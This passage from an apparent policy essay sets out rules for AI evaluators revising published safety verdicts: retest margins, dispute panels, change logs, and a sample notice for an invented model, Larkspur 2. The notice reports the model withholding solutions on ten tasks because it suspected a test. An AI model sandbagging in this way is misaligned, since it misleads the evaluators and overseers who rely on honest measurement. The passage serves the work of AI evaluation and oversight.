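| Release data or code where it is safe | Strong for checking. Outsiders reanalysed METR's public data | Developers may train on the material |
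| Tell everyone who heard the first verdict (proposal) | Moderate, from one case. The car-seat retraction got more than twice as many newspaper stories as the original report | Staff time |

Evaluators have a motive to pass off a correction as a response to new evidence, as Moody's did, because admitting poor work seems to lose them more trust. One test that makes this harder is whether a competent evaluator could have reached the first verdict using the published method and the evidence available at the time. If not, the revision is a correction.

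The size that triggers an announcement depends on the cause. Suppose an evaluator retests the model with the safeguard score of 70, using 200 fresh requests. The original interval was about six points either way, and it seems natural to announce any new score outside it. But the new score is noisy too. The 95% margin for the difference between the two scores is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.09,

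or nine points. An unchanged model would land outside the six-point interval about one time in six, and outside a nine-point one only one time in 20. An evaluator that retests 20 models a month would still raise about one false alarm a month. If it used a 99% margin, about 12 points, it would raise one every five months but miss more small changes.

Corrections need a trigger that doesn't depend on intervals, because when an evaluator rescores the same replies, the difference isn't due to chance. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was well inside the old interval, so a rule based on intervals would not have required METR to announce it. Evaluators should record every corrected figure in the log. They should also announce a correction separately if it changes a rating, reverses a ranking or moves a score by more than a small amount fixed in advance, such as two points. The announcement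 should always include the underlying score, because a change of grade can be trivial, as OpenAI's fall from C+ to C on the AI Safety Index was.

Once an evaluator confirms an error, it should put a warning on the old verdict within a couple of days, even if the new figures will take longer. Consumer Reports did this when it asked parents to suspend judgement on the car seats. Six months, the limit EU law sets for credit ratings, would be a sensible maximum for finishing the revision. An unconfirmed suspicion is harder to handle because, as with varenicline, a premature warning can do much of the damage of a wrong verdict.

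### When the company still disagrees

If the company still disputes a revision after the comment period, someone independent of both the company and the evaluator should review the disagreement. Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel of qualified evaluators who had no part in the original work. An independent administrator would choose the panel and pay its members from a reserve fund, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block the payments. Nobody has set up such a fund for AI. Until someone does, the company and the evaluator could each name one reviewer, and those two could choose a third.

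The panel should rule on facts and methods, such as whether the evaluator followed its own scoring rule. The revised verdict should stay up during the review, marked as disputed. If an objection were enough to suspend it, companies would object to every bad verdict.

The outside inquiry into Consumer Reports' car-seat error and Duke's reassessment of the rosiglitazone trial give this proposal moderate support, though reviewers can't recover data that nobody recorded. Finding reviewers may be the hardest part for AI. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff and contractors.

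### A model revision notice

This notice concerns an invented model, Larkspur 2, from an invented developer, Northfield.

> **Larkspur 2: cyberattack risk raised from low to moderate.** This is version 2, dated September 14, 2026; version 1, of March 9, 2026, remains online. We raised the rating because we corrected a mistake and received new evidence. Neither alone would have raised it, and the model has not changed. In version 1, we counted 28 of 200 tasks as solved, or 14% (95% interval 9% to 19%), which we rated low. Our scoring program had rejected ten correct solutions because the model had compressed the files. A researcher at another company told us on August 24, and we confirmed the error and put a warning on the rating two days later. The correction raised the score to 38 tasks, or 19% (14% to 24%), which is still low. In July, Northfield gave us reasoning logs that we did not have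 in March. In ten other tasks, the model had found the solution but withheld it because it suspected a test. Our published rule counts what a model can do, so we now count these tasks as solved, which raises the score to 48, or 24% (18% to 30%), and the rating to moderate. We also rescored the five other models that went through the same program; two gained one point, and no rating changed. We do not have their reasoning logs, so this result cannot support ranking Larkspur 2 against them. "Moderate" means 20% to 40%, and the true figure could still be slightly lower. By December 14 we will test the same model on 200 new tasks and combine the results. We will return the rating to low if the combined score is below 20% and raise it to high if the score is above 40%. Northfield accepts the correction but argues that withheld solutions should not count. Its full reply is attached, and three outside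 reviewers will report on this point by October 30. We have withheld the tasks and logs because they could help attackers, and at Northfield's request we removed one passage about training, which does not affect the rating. Northfield gave us free use of the model and no money. Our scoring code is online.

The admission of error comes near the top of the notice because many people will quote only the opening lines. People quoted METR's productivity update that way, without its caveats, and would probably leave out the notice's lower paragraphs too.

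Northfield's rating got worse because it shared its reasoning logs, while rivals that shared nothing kept their ratings. If that happens often, developers will learn to share less. Asking readers not to compare the models helps a little. The evaluator could also label the rivals' ratings "without reasoning logs", so that readers take the missing evidence into account. Kalkar and colleagues go further and suggest letting an evaluator publish "insufficient evidence" as its finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

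### The log and the yearly record

Each entry in the log should give the date, the cause, the old and new figures and a link to the notice. The log should stay online permanently, not just for the 12 months that CI Ratings promises. Arena's unexplained recalculation of Claude Fable 5's scores is good evidence that a log without reasons and figures has little use. Keeping a complete log takes little work, and SecureBio already promises a time-stamped changelog for its testing practices.

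A yearly record of how past verdicts held up is only a proposal. The closest example in AI may be METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which lists three months of revisions together: the new task suite, the productivity method that METR now calls unreliable, and the curve-fitting mistake. But the report covers the mistake only with the words "a modelling error correction" and a link, and METR doesn't tally how its earlier verdicts held up.

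A fuller record would include how many verdicts the evaluator rechecked, how many changed and why, and whether the changes helped or hurt each developer. Outsiders could use these figures to test whether the revisions were predictable or favoured anyone.

The record should also include how many later results fell inside the original intervals, and explain how many to expect. If an evaluator repeats 40 tests on unchanged models, with fresh samples of the original size, about 33 of the new scores should fall inside the old 95% intervals. The expected number is lower than 38, which is 95% of 40, because the new scores are noisy too. Without this explanation, a critic who expects 38 could mistake an honest evaluator for an overconfident one.

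BLS's archive is strong evidence that this kind of record can be used to test accusations, but there is no evidence that it raises trust. An evaluator that revises three verdicts a year will need many years of revisions before the record can show whether they favor anyone.

### Objections

Readers may well get tired of constant revisions and stop paying attention, though no experiment described here tested a long series of them. To avoid this, evaluators should group small changes into a scheduled update and send separate notices only for large ones. They shouldn't delay important revisions to keep their ratings stable, the way credit rating agencies do.

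A more serious objection is that openness helps developers train for the test. To check for this, SecureBio regularly compares models' results on its hidden tasks with their results on the tasks it shares. It also marks its files with canary strings, unique pieces of text that a model should be able to reproduce only if it has seen them. And it gives developers overall scores instead of results for each task, so they can't work on particular weaknesses.

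These precautions conflict with the rule about releasing data, because outsiders can't find faults in questions they can't see. One compromise is to publish the scoring code immediately and the tasks once the evaluator retires them. People could then check old verdicts without spoiling current tests, though the evaluator would have to keep writing new tasks. The notice can also reveal too much. The evaluator may report that a model recognised ten tasks as tests, but if the notice explains how, the developer can use the explanation and later models may learn from it.

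Some evidence is too dangerous ever to publish. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible but accepts "selective disclosure", which means withholding things such as datasets on biological weapons and jailbreaking methods. An evaluator can still publish the old and new ratings, the cause and the size of the change. It can also show the full evidence to a second evaluator, who then states publicly whether the evidence supports the revision. That is better than one organisation's word, but two evaluators with similar training and friends may make the same mistake. If the revision concerns a weakness that attackers could use now, the evaluator should change the rating at once but withhold the details until the developer has fixed the weakness.

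Some of these rules take much less work than others. Version numbers, test dates, a stated cause and a log entry need hours, whereas retesting every model may need weeks. Small evaluators will object that they don't have the staff to follow them all, and the common fund that Tech Policy Press proposes can't pay for rechecks until someone sets it up. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what matters for decisions. For revisions, that means rechecking the verdicts that buyers and regulators still use. An evaluator that can't recheck the others could give them an expiry date, after which the page would carry the label "not rechecked". Kalkar and colleagues would also let small organisations rely on written procedures and declarations of interest instead of a compliance department.

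Disclosure will not win over hostile critics, and some will use it against the evaluator. Gyges did this with METR's statement about its staff's social ties to AI companies, telling readers "You don't have to take my word" for it. But Gyges also praised METR's candour in the same passage, and if METR had kept quiet, a critic who discovered the ties could have attacked it for hiding them as well as for having them.

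The rules are mainly for readers who haven't made up their minds, because a good explanation increases their trust more than it increases a committed supporter's. The rules also help critics who are right. A developer that suspects bias could use the log and the yearly record to show that revisions keep going against it, and the evaluator would then have to explain why.
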